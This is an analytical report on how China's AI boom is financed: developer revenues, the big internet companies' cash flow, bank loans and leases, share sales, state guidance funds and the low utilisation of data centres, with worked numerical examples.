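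Chinese developers began charging more in 2026. Doubao tested subscriptions at 68, 200 and 500 yuan, and DeepSeek raised its prices in August. Developers are also selling more abroad. MiniMax earned 61% of its revenue outside China in the first half of the year, and Moonshot has earned more than half of its revenue from foreign users since late 2025. Foreign sales make developers less dependent on cautious Chinese customers but more exposed to foreign governments. Higher prices haven't yet made the developers more profitable. Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service, fell from 41% to 26% at Zhipu and from 25% to 18% at MiniMax between 2025 and the first half of 2026.

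Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, expects investment in AI computing to pay for itself within three years. To recover 932 billion yuan that fast, the whole industry would need to earn about 311 billion yuan a year after running costs. The models' recurring revenue is only about 72 billion yuan a year before those costs.

This comparison makes the position look worse than it is, because model revenue leaves out other money that data centres earn. Alibaba's AI-related products brought in 17.9 billion yuan from July to September, according to *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (Rao, 2026). At that rate, they would bring in about as much in a year as Rhodium's total for all Chinese models. Alibaba's figure is so large because it includes the computing it rents to other companies. This revenue equalled 35% of Alibaba's capital expenditure for the quarter, up from 18% in the previous quarter,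 partly because spending fell.

Tencent's advertising revenue rose 22% in the second quarter, and the company credits better AI recommendations for part of the increase.

Some of the money that cloud companies earn comes from investors in AI laboratories rather than from the laboratories' users. If a laboratory raises 10 billion yuan by selling new shares and spends 6 billion of it on Alibaba's servers, Alibaba's revenue rises by that 6 billion even if the laboratory earns almost nothing from users. That revenue would stop if investors refused to buy more shares.

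### Profits from shops, games and advertising

The big internet companies can keep losing money on AI as long as their older businesses do well. Tencent's *Announcement of the Results* (2026) reports an operating profit of 67.3 billion yuan for the second quarter. Its adjusted operating profit, which excludes items such as staff share awards, was 75.6 billion yuan and would have been 86.1 billion without its new AI products. Tencent could therefore afford the roughly 10.5 billion yuan that those products cost it in three months.

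Baidu is in a much weaker position. Its online marketing revenue, long its main source of cash, fell 19% in the second quarter, according to Huxiu's *大厂AI竞赛，从技术周期走进资本周期* (2026). Revenue from AI cloud infrastructure grew 50%, but that business needs heavy investment.

In 2025, 57% of the cloud companies' revenue depended on Chinese consumers, through online shopping, entertainment and advertising. This dependence is the most direct way China's slump affects its AI budgets. But competition can matter more than total consumer spending. Alibaba's e-commerce profit fell 44% in the year to March 2026, mainly because of a price war with JD.com and Meituan over fast delivery. From July to September 2026, retail sales were still weak, but Alibaba's e-commerce profit more than tripled from a year earlier to 38.9 billion yuan. Rao reports that Alibaba mainly credits its delivery business and more efficient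 operations for the increase.

That profit covered the 10.5 billion yuan that Alibaba's AI laboratories and apps lost in the quarter, but it was not enough to also cover the company's 50.5 billion yuan of capital expenditure.

### Why the cash-flow figures differ

Free cash flow is the cash left from a company's operations after its capital expenditure. Reports give different figures for Alibaba because they cover different periods. Alibaba's annual results show free cash flow of −46.6 billion yuan for the year to March 2026. The figure was −44.7 billion yuan for April to June 2026 and −34.5 billion yuan for July to September. Alibaba's negative free cash flow in April to June was therefore almost as large as in the whole previous year.

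The table breaks down the second quarter for three companies, using figures from Alibaba's June-quarter filing, Tencent's results release and, for Baidu, Huxiu.

| Billion yuan, April–June 2026 | Alibaba | Tencent | Baidu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | 22.9 | 52.7 | 3.4 |
| Payments for capital expenditure | −67.7 | −59.3 | −11.4 |
| Payments for media content and leases | not deducted | −7.2 | not deducted |
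| **Free cash flow** | −44.7 | −13.8 | −8.0 |

Tencent's definition, unlike Alibaba's, also deducts payments for media content and leases. Without those deductions, Tencent's outflow would have been 6.6 billion yuan. Tencent reports capital expenditure of 52.8 billion yuan for the quarter, less than the 59.3 billion in the table, because companies often pay for equipment earlier or later than they record it.

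The largest complication is Tencent's advance payments for computing. Tencent says its free cash flow would have been a positive 37.6 billion yuan without them, so they must have come to about 51.4 billion. They reduced cash from operations and didn't count as capital expenditure. Including them, Tencent's cash spending on computing and other long-lasting assets was nearly twice its capital expenditure figure.

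Rhodium Group reports that the combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to −16 billion in the first half of 2026. The second-quarter figures in the table add up to about −66 billion, so their combined free cash flow in the first quarter must have been about +50 billion. Without Tencent's prepayments, the half-year total would have been +35 billion.

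Leaving out the prepayments would make Tencent's finances look too strong, since they paid for computing the company needs. But if they covered purchases Tencent would otherwise have made later, its finances should look better over the next few quarters. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the company was concentrating its purchases in 2026 and 2027 and that they shouldn't expect the same spending every year.

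American companies have a similar problem. The combined free cash flow of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle fell from $191 billion in 2025 to $14 billion in the first half of 2026.

### Loans, bonds and leases

When profits don't cover their spending, American companies mostly issue bonds. The same five raised a net $163 billion of debt in the first half of 2026, up from $90 billion in all of 2025. Chinese companies rely more on bank loans and share sales. Banks require less disclosure from them than bond investors do, and the banks accept data centres as security.

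Chinese companies have issued bonds before. In June, Alibaba owed about 180 billion yuan on bonds and notes, and 87 billion on bank loans. But its net new borrowing that quarter, 11 billion yuan, came from banks. Moody's thinks Chinese companies could issue more bonds abroad.

Loans in China are cheap. Tencent's long-term yuan loans had a median interest rate of 2.8% in 2025, compared with an average of about 4.4% on the long-term bonds of the big American cloud companies. Rhodium Group's *China's Financial and Fiscal Decay* (2026) explains that Chinese banks struggle to find customers willing to pay more than 3% and lend a growing share of their money to state-owned companies, which can push for lower rates.

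Cheap credit gives AI companies only limited help. On a loan of 100 billion yuan, the lower rate saves 1.6 billion yuan a year. If the money buys chips that last five years, those chips lose 20 billion yuan of value a year, so a company that can't find customers is in trouble at either rate. Falling prices can also cancel out the savings. If a company's own prices fall 2% a year, a loan at 2.8% is as much of a burden as a loan at about 4.8% would be with stable prices.

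ByteDance has borrowed the most. In September it was finalising a three-year loan of $29.6 billion, coordinated by the American banks Citigroup and JPMorgan Chase, according to Caixin's *ByteDance Gets $29.6 Billion Loan to Fuel AI Ambitions* (2026). Huxiu says about 30 banks took part.

How much ByteDance needs depends on which report of its budget is right. Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) reported in May that the company was discussing capital spending of up to $70 billion. In August, Huxiu said ByteDance had raised its plan from 160 billion yuan to more than 200 billion yuan, or about $30 billion.

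Rhodium's forecast suggests an amount between the two. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu spent 208 billion yuan in the first half of 2026. If they spend the same in the second half, about 516 billion yuan of Rhodium's total is left for everyone else. Spending of $70 billion (about 470 billion yuan) by ByteDance would leave less than 50 billion yuan for Huawei, the telecom companies and all the others, which seems too little.

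ByteDance made a profit of about $50 billion in 2025, so it could pay for a $30 billion annual budget from profits alone. With a $70 billion budget and the same profits, it would be $20 billion short each year. The loan would cover that shortfall for about a year and a half, and ByteDance would have to repay or refinance it in 2029.

Short loans are riskier for borrowers than long ones because lenders may refuse to renew them or charge more. Alphabet sold bonds in Australia in August with terms of up to 20 years, long enough to outlast several generations of chips. But American companies have also come to depend on lenders' confidence. Torsten Slok of Apollo calculates that investors offered nearly $5 for every dollar of bonds the big cloud companies sold in February, but less than $2 in July. *The AI boom's next bottleneck is money, not chips* (Hoffman, 2026) describes lenders' growing fear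 and exasperation in October.

American laboratories can also borrow with help from their partners. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, investors have lent nearly $50 billion for chips and data centres that Anthropic will use, and Google and the chip designer Broadcom have promised to cover some payments under certain conditions. Chinese laboratories have little that a bank would accept as security, so they depend mainly on selling shares.

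Smaller data-centre companies in China often use leases. In a *sale and leaseback*, a company sells its chips to a leasing firm for cash and then rents them back. More than half of the new computing-centre projects in the first half of 2026 involved leasing, according to Huxiu.

Leasing chips moves the financial risk to the leasing firm. Suppose a leasing firm pays 100 million yuan for chips and collects 25 million in rent before its customer goes bankrupt. If the used chips then sell for 40 million, the firm loses 35 million. In Sichuan, a company that had financed its chips through leasing went bankrupt, and 15 licensed leasing companies lost money.

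The large American companies use leases too, and Moody's puts their commitments at about $1.2 trillion. They mostly lease data centres rather than chips, often for 15 to 20 years, so they will have to keep paying rent even if demand for AI falls.

### Share sales and the falling market

Alibaba raised HK$80 billion ($10.2 billion) in August by selling 710 million new shares, and said it would spend all of it on AI. Orders soon exceeded the shares on offer. The new shares equalled about 3.8% of its existing shares, so current owners' stakes shrank only slightly. Huxiu points out that Alibaba already had plenty of cash. It sold shares because a data centre takes years to earn back its cost, and a company never has to repay its shareholders.

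The laboratories need share sales far more. Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot together raised 9 billion yuan in 2025 and 179 billion yuan (about $26 billion) in the first eight months of 2026. Anthropic alone raised more than $80 billion when it went public in November, according to the New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *China's AI Ambitions Are Running Into a Money Problem* (2026).

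Much of this fundraising took place during a boom. In May, Caixin's *China's Tech Sector Catches AI Funding Fever* (2026) described companies running several funding rounds at once. Then share prices collapsed. The STAR 50 fell 44%, far more than America's Nasdaq, which was 18% below its record in late November.

Yardeni Research thinks the crash threatens Beijing's hope of turning savers into investors in AI. Property makes up about 70% of Chinese household wealth and no longer looks safe, so Beijing wants shares to take its place. But families who have lived through several crashes, including one in 2015 that required a state rescue, won't buy shares unless they expect prices to rise.

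A lower share price hurts a company when it sells new shares, but trading in existing shares doesn't bring it any money. Suppose a laboratory worth 100 billion yuan wants to raise 10 billion. The new investors would own 9% of it. If its value first falls by 44%, they would own 15%. The laboratory can still raise the money, but its founders and earlier investors give up more of the company, and after a few rounds of fundraising like this they may refuse.

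Beijing's efforts to stop the fall in share prices may make it harder for companies to raise money. Premier Li Qiang said in November that stabilising the capital markets was the top priority for the rest of the year. Regulators made it easier for companies to buy back their own shares and discouraged stock market listings and large share sales, according to Ma. These measures support share prices partly by preventing companies from raising new money, which was the main reason for wanting high prices.

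Yardeni's argument applies best to the laboratories and to young chip companies. ByteDance and Tencent can pay with profits and loans. The STAR 50 is also a poor guide to how investors value the biggest spenders, because Alibaba's and Tencent's shares trade in Hong Kong and ByteDance is private. Alibaba found more than enough buyers in late August, about a month after the STAR 50 started to fall.

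### Whether money will matter more than chips

According to Stan, Logan Wright, who wrote Rhodium's study with Endeavour Tian, said finance was more decisive than chips in the long run. The article also quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng: "We simply can't afford to train the largest models."

Liang's remark is ambiguous evidence. DeepSeek may be unable to afford such models partly because chips are scarce and therefore expensive. Huxiu reported that investors were valuing the company at roughly $80 billion, about 163 times its annual recurring revenue. At that valuation, selling 5% of the company would raise about $4 billion. DeepSeek's income can't pay for the largest models, but investors might fund them.

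The big companies still have large reserves. Tencent had 511 billion yuan in cash at the end of June, and stakes in other companies worth about 875 billion. Its *net cash* (cash minus debt) fell from 146.9 billion to 58.2 billion yuan in a single quarter, but free cash flow accounts for only 13.8 billion of that drop. Tencent spent HK$16.9 billion buying back shares, and dividends and other investments probably explain much of the rest. A company desperate for money would probably have stopped buying back shares first. Alphabet, by contrast, bought back none of its ordinary shares in the first half of 2026.

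Alibaba expects to spend most heavily in 2027 and the first half of 2028, and to have positive cash flow again in the second half of 2028. It had 474.5 billion yuan in cash and other liquid investments at the end of June 2026. Adding the share sale (about 69.5 billion yuan) and subtracting the outflow for July to September leaves about 510 billion yuan for the next seven quarters. This money would last until the end of June 2028 even if the outflow averaged as much as 73 billion yuan a quarter, more than twice the latest rate. Alibaba would have trouble sooner if lenders refused to refinance its debts, which were about 267 billion yuan in June 2026.

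Moody's also considers large cash balances a strength and thinks they can absorb heavy spending for 12 to 24 months without much damage to creditworthiness. That is reassuring for 2027 but doesn't contradict Wright, whose claim is about the longer run.

Tencent's capital expenditure declined during 2025 because it couldn't get enough AI chips, although it had plenty of cash. Its spending surged in 2026, when chips became easier to buy. The surge used up its spare cash flow, so the company would now have to borrow or draw on its reserves if many more chips became available.

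Rhodium forecasts that the industry will need about 360 billion yuan more in 2027 than in 2026. If cash from operations doesn't grow, companies will have to raise all of that elsewhere. The amount equals about five share sales the size of Alibaba's, or nearly two loans the size of ByteDance's. China's banks could lend this much, since it is less than a thousandth of the country's total debt, but they may hesitate if AI companies' margins keep shrinking.

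Wright is probably right about the independent laboratories if share prices stay low. But for Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the evidence up to late 2026 suggests that government restrictions are a bigger constraint than money. In November Wu said that Alibaba might reduce its long-term computing targets and investment plans, and he blamed changes in governments' rules on computing, not a shortage of funds. The same month, Tencent said its next model would be late, and *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (EconoTimes, 2026) attributes the delay to the chip restrictions.

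Companies have a reason to blame Washington, because investors forgive an export ban more easily than a bad investment. But Alibaba's cloud business partly supports Wu's explanation. Its revenue grew 53% and its adjusted profit 121% in the latest quarter, so Alibaba had good commercial reasons to keep building.

### How a shortage of money would show

Tencent's next few results will show whether its cash problem was temporary. If free cash flow recovers as the prepayments shrink, the second-quarter shortfall was mostly due to the timing of those payments. If it stays negative for a year without new prepayments, Tencent's AI spending has outgrown its income.

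Loan terms should give an earlier warning than company accounts. If banks were losing confidence, they would charge ByteDance more, lend for shorter periods or ask for more collateral. Alibaba might have to offer new shares at a steep discount. More failures among leasing customers would be another warning sign, particularly if used chips sold for much less than lenders had expected.

Sales of other businesses are harder to interpret. Alibaba agreed in August to sell its games company Lingxi, reportedly for more than $2 billion, and ByteDance is selling the games studio Moonton for over $6 billion. Both companies appear to be moving money to a more promising business. It would be more worrying if Tencent sold its best investments at low prices to pay for servers.

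*Tencent's AI compute bill outgrew its cash flow* (The Next Web) reports that Tencent could rent out its computing power if its own AI products disappoint. This would work while computing is scarce, but if several companies tried it at once, rental prices would fall and they would all earn less than planned.

The clearest sign that China's technology companies could not pay for the computing would be chips going unsold while companies cut back training for lack of funds. Independent AI laboratories would probably run short of money first, because they have no income from online shops or games.

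## Whether state funding and overcapacity build an industry or waste money

AI startups depend on outside investors, and in China most of those investors' money now comes from the state. State-owned bodies supplied 82% of the new money in Chinese venture capital funds in 2024, according to Leia Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, published the article in August 2026 after interviewing investors and startup staff in China. The state's share was so high partly because private funding had collapsed. Total venture fundraising in 2024 was close to its lowest in a decade.

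### Why private investors left

Foreign investors took part in 54.8% of Chinese venture deals by value in 2018, but only about 20% in 2023. Tensions with the United States drove many away. In August 2023 Washington announced limits on American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing, and many firms left China or split off their Chinese branches before the rules took effect in January 2025. Funds that raise money in dollars collected nearly 14% of China's venture capital in 2021 and barely 1% by early 2025.

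Chinese investors couldn't fill the gap, because new rules in 2018 restricted the savings products that had supplied most private money at home. In 2021 regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, took action against other internet companies, and forced the ride-hailing company DiDi off the New York Stock Exchange. Meanwhile, the US government threatened to remove Chinese companies from American exchanges in a dispute over audits.

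Blocked listings badly hurt venture investment because a fund earns nothing until it sells its shares. Suppose a fund puts 10 million yuan into each of 20 startups, and 19 fail. If the last one's value grows 40-fold, the fund's stake is worth 400 million yuan, twice what the fund spent. But if that company can't list and nobody buys it, the fund can't repay its own investors, who then won't put money into another fund.

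Money has since returned to AI. In the first quarter of 2026, investors put over 110 billion yuan ($16.2 billion) into Chinese AI startups, 185% more than a year earlier, according to Lee. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together raised about $172 billion in the same quarter.

### What Stanford's comparison leaves out

Stanford's AI Index puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. These figures exclude state funding and what large companies spend from their own profits. Bank of America forecast up to $98 billion in Chinese AI capital expenditure for 2025, including $56 billion from the government and $24 billion from internet companies, according to Tech Wire Asia (2025).

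The gap is smaller for capital expenditure. Lee cites estimates by Capital Group, an American investment firm, that big technology companies spent $425 billion in the United States and $57 billion in China in 2025, a ratio of about 7.5 to 1. Adding Stanford's figures to Capital Group's American total and Bank of America's Chinese total gives about $711 billion for the United States and $110 billion for China, a ratio of roughly 6 to 1. These totals count some money twice, because laboratories spend investors' money on using servers that other companies have bought.

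Stanford's ratio is still a useful guide to how much risk private investors will take on new companies.

### From the national fund to the company

Much of the state's money reaches startups through *government guidance funds*, which invest public and private money in sectors the government favours. By the end of 2024, investors had committed 7.7 trillion yuan to these funds but had not necessarily paid it all in. Nearly a quarter of the money the funds invested between 2000 and 2023 went to AI-related companies.

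Beijing set up a 60 billion yuan fund for AI in January 2025. Less than a year later it added a 100 billion yuan fund for startups in several technologies. Wang describes how money from the larger fund reaches a company:

1. The national fund puts money into three regional funds, which cover Beijing and its surroundings, the Yangtze River Delta, and the area around Hong Kong and Shenzhen.
2. The regional funds put money into smaller funds, usually run by private venture capital firms.
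3. The private managers choose companies and buy shares in them.

Other investors add money along the way, which Beijing hopes will turn its 100 billion yuan into a trillion. If every yuan attracted two more at each of the first two steps, 1 yuan would become 3 and then 9. But eight of those nine would belong to investors with their own goals and deadlines.

Local officials change posts every three to five years and need results before their next review, so many require the companies they fund to spend part of the money locally. A city might invest 100 million yuan in a Beijing laboratory on condition that it open an office in the investing city, whether or not the laboratory needs one.

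Private managers protect themselves with buyback clauses, which appear in more than 80% of Chinese venture and private-equity deals. If the company misses a target, such as a date for listing on the stock market, it must buy back the investor's shares with interest. Suppose an investor pays 50 million yuan for shares, with 8% interest compounded annually and a five-year deadline for listing. A company that misses the deadline owes 73.5 million yuan, and it has probably already spent the original 50 million on chips and salaries. In about two-thirds of these deals the founder is personally liable too, and founders who can't pay can end up on a national blacklist of debtors.

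China's Supreme People's Court has also advised that investors must use a buyback right within six months, so each investor rushes to claim before the others. National funds nominally invest for 15 to 20 years, but by the time the money reaches a company, investors often want it back within three to five years.

This complicates Guo and Xu's argument about soft budget constraints. Startups with buyback clauses face a very hard constraint, but it depends on a deadline rather than on how promising their research is. A laboratory that needs eight years to develop a new kind of chip could fail, while a company with an unoriginal chatbot survives because it found customers quickly. Local state companies, which can borrow from state banks, face much less pressure to close a bad project.

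### Why so many investors choose the same industry

When Beijing names a priority, local governments rewrite the aims of their funds to match it, and private fund managers follow. Following Beijing is safe for an official's career, since nobody will blame one city for a failure that dozens of others shared.

Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, has a 3 billion yuan fund for computing, AI and related industries, and gives out 50 million yuan a year in computing vouchers, according to Lian Peng (2026). Zhang Lulu and Xu Wuxin (2026) describe a similar programme in Jiujiang, a much less prominent city on the Yangtze. The city has a 2 billion yuan guidance fund that prioritises electricity and computing, and it subsidises companies that use them.

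Humanoid robots attracted investors in the same way. The industry ministry published guidelines for them in November 2023, and more than 150 manufacturers entered the market within two years. In the first nine months of 2025, Chinese startups working on robots and similar machines raised about 50 billion yuan in 610 funding rounds, an average of only 82 million yuan each.

State funding doesn't explain all of this herding. China already had at least 130 large language models by mid-2023, about 40% of the world total and a year and a half before the national AI fund. ChatGPT's success had also persuaded private companies to enter the market. American investors follow fashion too, but they put much more money into a few companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI received 67% of the world's AI venture funding in the first quarter of 2026.

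### What the money has bought

Competition among China's many language models cut the price of using them by more than 90%. Customers of China's public clouds used 536.7 trillion tokens in the first half of 2025, nearly five times as many as in all of 2024, so average monthly use was almost ten times as high. At a tenth of the price, ten times the use brings in no extra revenue, but developers need far more computing power to supply it.

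Use abroad has grown as well. In February 2026 Chinese models overtook American ones on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026) reports that by early August they had led for 15 weeks in a row. Chinese open models also made up about 41% of downloads in March on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. These figures show that many foreign developers like Chinese models, but OpenRouter's figures leave out customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and the companies that make the models earn nothing from a download.

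About 80,000 Chinese AI companies have closed in the past two years. This count is weak evidence of waste without figures for how much each company had spent, because a two-person firm that added a chatbot to a website counts the same as a laboratory with thousands of chips.

Wang compares AI with electric cars. About 500 ventures entered that industry between 2015 and 2019, and roughly 400 closed after subsidies began to shrink in 2020. The survivors' low costs made them very competitive abroad, but analysts expect only 15 of the remaining 129 electric and hybrid brands to be financially viable by 2030. On that forecast, eliminating the weaker companies takes about 15 years, which is too long for AI companies using scarce chips.

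It is also hard to know what China would have achieved without the state's money. DeepSeek grew out of a private hedge fund, and Alibaba paid for its models largely from its own business. The state's contribution is clearer in chips. Its main chip fund raised about 687 billion yuan in three rounds from 2014 to 2024 and backed SMIC, which now makes Huawei's processors. Chips are the tighter limit on China's best models, so this money could be worthwhile even if much of it earned a poor return.

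### How empty the data centres are

Several reports say that Chinese data centres run at only 20% to 30% of capacity. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough* gives this range for some centres in western China, while TechRadar's *Like with EVs, China could flood its domestic market* gives it for many centres across the country. But *算力供给要避免“一哄而上”* (2026), in the Communist Party newspaper Study Times, puts national occupancy at 71.4%. An industry ministry official had announced that figure in July, according to Yicai's *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (2026).

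The two claims are about different things. The 71.4% is the share of rack space that holds equipment, whether or not it is in use. Guo Jin (2026), an economist at the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, puts the use of China's AI computing at 36.8% in *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”*. Guo says the largest AI centres have filled over 70% of their racks but use only 25% to 40% of their servers' capacity.

Suppose a data centre has room for 1,000 servers, and its customers have installed 714, which do 30% of the work they could. An accurate report could give the centre's occupancy as 71.4%, its server use as 30%, or its output as 21% of what it could do with every space filled and every server fully used.

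Everlyn and colleagues instead tracked more than 1,000 facilities, building by building, and added up the electrical capacity each can supply. Their total of 24 gigawatts includes empty halls and idle servers. They accept that vacancy is high but reject the idea that China's data centres are simply empty. ByteDance alone occupies about a fifth of the national total, and new AI data centres fill up fast. Many older buildings were designed to rent small spaces to many customers, and the Study Times says their low-power racks are most at risk of a glut.

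Guo Jin contrasts China's idle computing with an expected vacancy rate of 1% in North American data centres. But that rate measures empty space, and American companies can also leave chips idle in the halls they rent. The closest Chinese figure is the 28.6% of rack space without equipment. The gap is still large, but smaller than the one between 1% and 63%.

Customers can also pay for computing they don't use. Fang Lei, chairman of a Chinese computing provider, said in *从一度电到“一度算力” 寻找智能时代的计量标尺* (Wang Jinghan and Yang Jie, 2026) that most customers other than model developers struggle to use more than 20% of the chips they rent for a single purpose. He sells computing by the amount used, so he has a reason to stress this. The owner of such chips earns full rent even though the chips add little to China's AI output.

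### Who owns the idle chips

The best computing centres are short of capacity even though average use is low. The Economic Daily's *“算力荒”“算力躺”并存怎么破* (2026) reports that a leading model company stopped taking new subscribers because it was close to its computing limit. The big internet companies' own clusters are full, while local state companies and smaller operators own most of the idle capacity.

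Guo Jin finds the same division between chip brands. Centres with Nvidia or Huawei chips run almost at capacity, while those with lesser-known brands are mostly idle, partly because customers would have to rewrite their software. Among centres with around a thousand chips, the best reach 60% to 85% use, but most state-owned and western ones reach only 25% to 45%.

Location explains some of this. Western China has 32.6% of the country's AI computing but only 11% of the demand, by market estimates. Signals between some regions and Shanghai take up to 100 milliseconds, which is too slow for services that must react instantly. Distance matters much less for training a model, and signals from Inner Mongolia's data centres can reach Beijing within 5 milliseconds.

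The Study Times puts much of the blame on local governments that secured land and bought weak chips before they had customers. But better management can rescue some of these computing centres. Use at one project had been persistently low but rose above 80% after it brought in the manufacturer's engineers, according to the Economic Daily. *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), a report by the state research institute CAICT, adds that small and medium-sized centres are good enough to run finished models or adapt small ones.

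How heavily chips are used can determine whether a state investment makes or loses money. Suppose a local state company borrows 1 billion yuan at 3% to buy chips that last five years. Each year the chips lose 200 million yuan of value, interest costs 30 million, and electricity and staff cost 70 million. If the chips would earn 400 million yuan a year at full use, the company loses 180 million a year at 30% use and makes 20 million at 80%.

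### Whether the state can keep paying

China's tax, fee and land revenue fell by almost 1.1 trillion yuan in 2025, to 25.8 trillion, less than in 2019. Rhodium Group calculates that the fall was larger than all of China's investment in AI and robotics hardware that year. Revenue from land sales was 4.15 trillion yuan, less than half its 2021 peak. Taxes and fees came to 15.4% of GDP, down from 21.7% in 2015 and below the average of about 34% in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

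Such a low share suggests that China could tax more. But higher taxes on consumption would discourage households from spending, and ending tax rebates for exporters would hurt the part of the economy that is growing.

The banks are weaker too. Their new lending over the previous 12 months fell from more than 24 trillion yuan in early 2023 to 15.6 trillion in January 2026. The gap between what they charge borrowers and what they pay for funds has shrunk from about 2.7 percentage points in 2014 to 1.4, so they have less profit to cover bad loans. Rhodium Group sees little difference between public spending and state-directed lending, because the same state banks finance both and the same local companies spend the money.

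Local governments have the least room to spend. *Why China’s debt keeps climbing while others’ have eased*, by Li Xunlei, chief economist at the Chinese brokerage Zhongtai, reports that their debt rose from 21.2% of GDP at the end of 2019 to 36.8% in March 2025, excluding many debts held by companies they own. Li estimates that the return on investment in China fell from a peak above 20% to 7.7% in 2019. He wants less spent on transport in places that are losing people, which could free money for technology. Computers, software and communications make up only about 10% of Chinese investment, compared with more than half in the United States.

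In July 2026 the state planning agency said it expected 4 trillion yuan ($589 billion) of new direct investment in computing networks between 2026 and 2030. This is twice the figure officials gave for a related plan in January 2025. Trivium China's *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) dismissed that earlier figure as "peanuts" beside American spending. The new plan covers large AI clusters and a system for sharing computing between regions, according to the People's Daily's *超六成算力纳入监测，一体化算力网如何建？* (2026).

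But Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026) reports that the agency said companies would provide most of the 4 trillion yuan. The total averages 800 billion yuan a year, less than the 932 billion that Rhodium Group expects Chinese companies to spend on AI in 2026, so much of the plan may be a forecast of what companies would have spent anyway. Banks will lend some of the money. The Bank of China and its partners have promised at least 300 billion yuan for computing by 2030, according to the Economic Information Daily's *全国一体化算力监测落地 算力网建设提速* (2026).

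Even if the state paid the full 800 billion yuan a year, that would be only about 3% of its revenue from taxes, fees and land. The central government can keep funding a few national priorities for years. Funding is weaker at the regional level, where local governments are supposed to add their own money. By the end of 2024, guidance funds other than those for public-private infrastructure had commitments of 6.44 trillion yuan, 62% of their targets.

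A shortage of local money could reduce waste, because poor cities would build fewer data centres that have no customers. But officials who have lost land revenue could also become more desperate for any project that raises local GDP, which would increase waste.

### The campaign against involution

Xi Jinping has publicly questioned whether every province needs to develop AI, computing and electric vehicles. The planning agency has told local governments to avoid duplicate projects and has tightened approval for data centres. More than 100 data-centre projects have been scrapped. Officials have drafted a ban on selling below cost and arranged a few mergers. Wang thinks the campaign has achieved little so far. Many industry observers doubt that Beijing will enforce it, because low prices help spread new technology.

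Some of the rules are also hard to apply. The Strategist reports that data centres must reach at least 60% utilisation, and that cities whose existing centres are below 50% may not build new large ones. The national average already meets the 60% minimum if utilisation means filled rack space, but falls far short if it means working servers.

A ban on selling below cost has a similar problem. Suppose a million tokens cost 1 yuan to produce and their share of the model's training cost is 3 yuan. A price of 2 yuan would cover the production cost but not all of the training cost, and officials would have to decide whether that is legal.

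Yicai's *以市场化机制解决算力供给结构性矛盾* (2026) says the underlying problem is local governments' incentive to build. A data centre brings tax revenue to a city and raises its GDP, and construction counts towards GDP even if the centre never has a customer. Until that incentive changes, a new national computing plan will encourage local officials to build even as the campaign tells them to hold back.

DeepSeek and other developers raised prices in 2026, probably more because of a shortage of good chips than because of the campaign, since price wars continued in other industries.

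### The Carnegie Endowment's doubts

Wang's colleague Scott Singer was more pessimistic a year earlier. His *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy* (2025) argued that Beijing was repeating a method that had worked for the internet. In the mid-2010s the government announced a priority, private investors and local governments funded many attempts, and the successful ones spread. But mobile payments and food delivery used technology that already worked, so companies mainly needed money to find customers. A hospital may need years to fit AI into its records, routines and legal duties.

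Singer thought China lacked investors willing to wait that long. Venture funding had fallen to $4.7 billion in the second quarter of 2025, its lowest in a decade, and he expected slow growth and local debt to stop the state from covering the shortfall.

The recovery in 2026 disproved part of this forecast, at least for companies that develop models. His point about patience holds up better, because much of the new money went to a few well-known laboratories, and buyback clauses suit neither a three-year hospital project nor basic research.

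Wang, by contrast, thinks Chinese AI companies are held back by a lack of customers rather than money, and must find many of those customers abroad because the home market is crowded. The accounts of InnoLight, a Chinese maker of optical parts for data centres, partly support this. In the first half of 2026 its overseas revenue tripled to 39.6 billion yuan, while its revenue in mainland China grew just 7.7% to 2.2 billion, according to Lee. But InnoLight is only one supplier, and ByteDance and Alibaba were greatly increasing their spending at the time.

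### Telling useful excess from waste

Some spare capacity is sensible in a fast-growing industry. In *谋算力也应提效能*, a commentary for the People's Daily, Meng Fanzhe (2026) compares computing with China's power system, where building ahead of demand worked. Sixth Tone makes a similar comparison with "dark fibre", the unused telecom cables that later proved useful, and suggests that idle data centres could give startups cheap computing.

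How much money an idle data centre wastes depends largely on how long its equipment lasts. Suppose a data centre costs 100 million yuan, with 70 million spent on chips that last five years and 30 million on a building and power supply that last 20. After two idle years, the chips have lost 28 million yuan in value and the rest only 3 million. Building early therefore wastes little money if the owner waits to buy the chips. China has little reason to buy them early because, according to Everlyn and colleagues, its builders routinely finish a 100-megawatt data centre in under a year.

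Chips lose value at different speeds. Some high-end chips in China still sell for 70% of their original price after five years because new ones are so hard to get. A local government that bought those made a good investment by luck, but one that bought an obscure brand with poor software may own chips that nobody will rent at any price.

The amount wasted also depends on what happens when a project fails. Much of the investment in a failed laboratory survives if its engineers and chips move quickly to a stronger competitor, but they stay where they are least useful if the city keeps the laboratory open with loans. China now monitors over 60% of its computing centrally, which should make idle machines easier to find, but using them together is difficult because different brands work poorly with one another.

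Subsidising customers tests demand better than subsidising construction. When a city gives small firms vouchers for computing, the firms can choose the data centre that works best, and bad centres stay empty. But vouchers can hide a lack of demand if firms accept free computing they would never buy. The excess capacity will have been useful if those firms keep renting it once they have to pay the full price.
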